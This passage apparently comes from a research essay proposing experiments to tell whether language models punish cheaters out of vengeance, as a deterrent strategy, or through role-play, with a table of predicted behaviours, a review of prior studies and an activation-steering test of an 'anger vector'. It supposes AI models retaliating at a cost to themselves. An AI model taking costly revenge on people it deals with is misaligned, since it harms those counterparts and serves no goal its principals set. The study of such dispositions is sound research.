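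Paying to punish would not prove that an agent is vengeful, since the agent could be keeping an earlier commitment or playing a character. Researchers would therefore have to vary the situation. The table shows what they could expect from an agent that punishes only as a means to another goal, a vengeful agent, and one that plays whatever character the prompt suggests.

| Situation | Instrumental | Vengeful | Role-playing |
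|---|---|---|---|
| Last deal, nobody will know | Keeps the $10 | Pays | Depends on the character |
| They will trade again, and $10 buys either protection from the cheat or a $50 loss for it | Buys whichever prevents more cheating | May choose the loss even if protection works better | Depends on the character |
| The loss was an accident | Punishes only if that would prevent more accidents | May forgive | Depends on the character |
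| The prompt describes a calm or a vindictive character | Changes little | Still tends to retaliate | Changes a lot |

The test should give the model no earlier chance to make threats, so that it has no commitment to keep. Researchers would also have to check that the model understood the payoffs, because Claude sometimes confused cooperation with defection.

Role-play and vengefulness aren't sharply distinct in a language model, because post-training gives the model a character. If a model retaliates only when a prompt asks for a vindictive character, role-play is the better explanation. If it retaliates in ways that leave it worse off under many different prompts, including ones that ask for calm, it has a lasting tendency to take revenge, even if it learned that tendency by imitating people.

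None of the studies above made this whole comparison. Liu and colleagues came closest. Punishers in their study had to give something up and gained no future benefit, but the models weren't the victims and had personas. The models in Affonso's games were victims and knew which round was the last, but retaliating earned them points. Ufeoshi and colleagues tested how models respond to apologies, but their models also didn't have to give anything up to retaliate.

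Researchers could use Anthropic's method to measure whether the anger vector becomes active on its own when someone cheats the model, and then suppress it. If the model stopped paying for pointless punishment but still punished when that would deter further cheating, the two kinds of punishment would have different causes inside the model.
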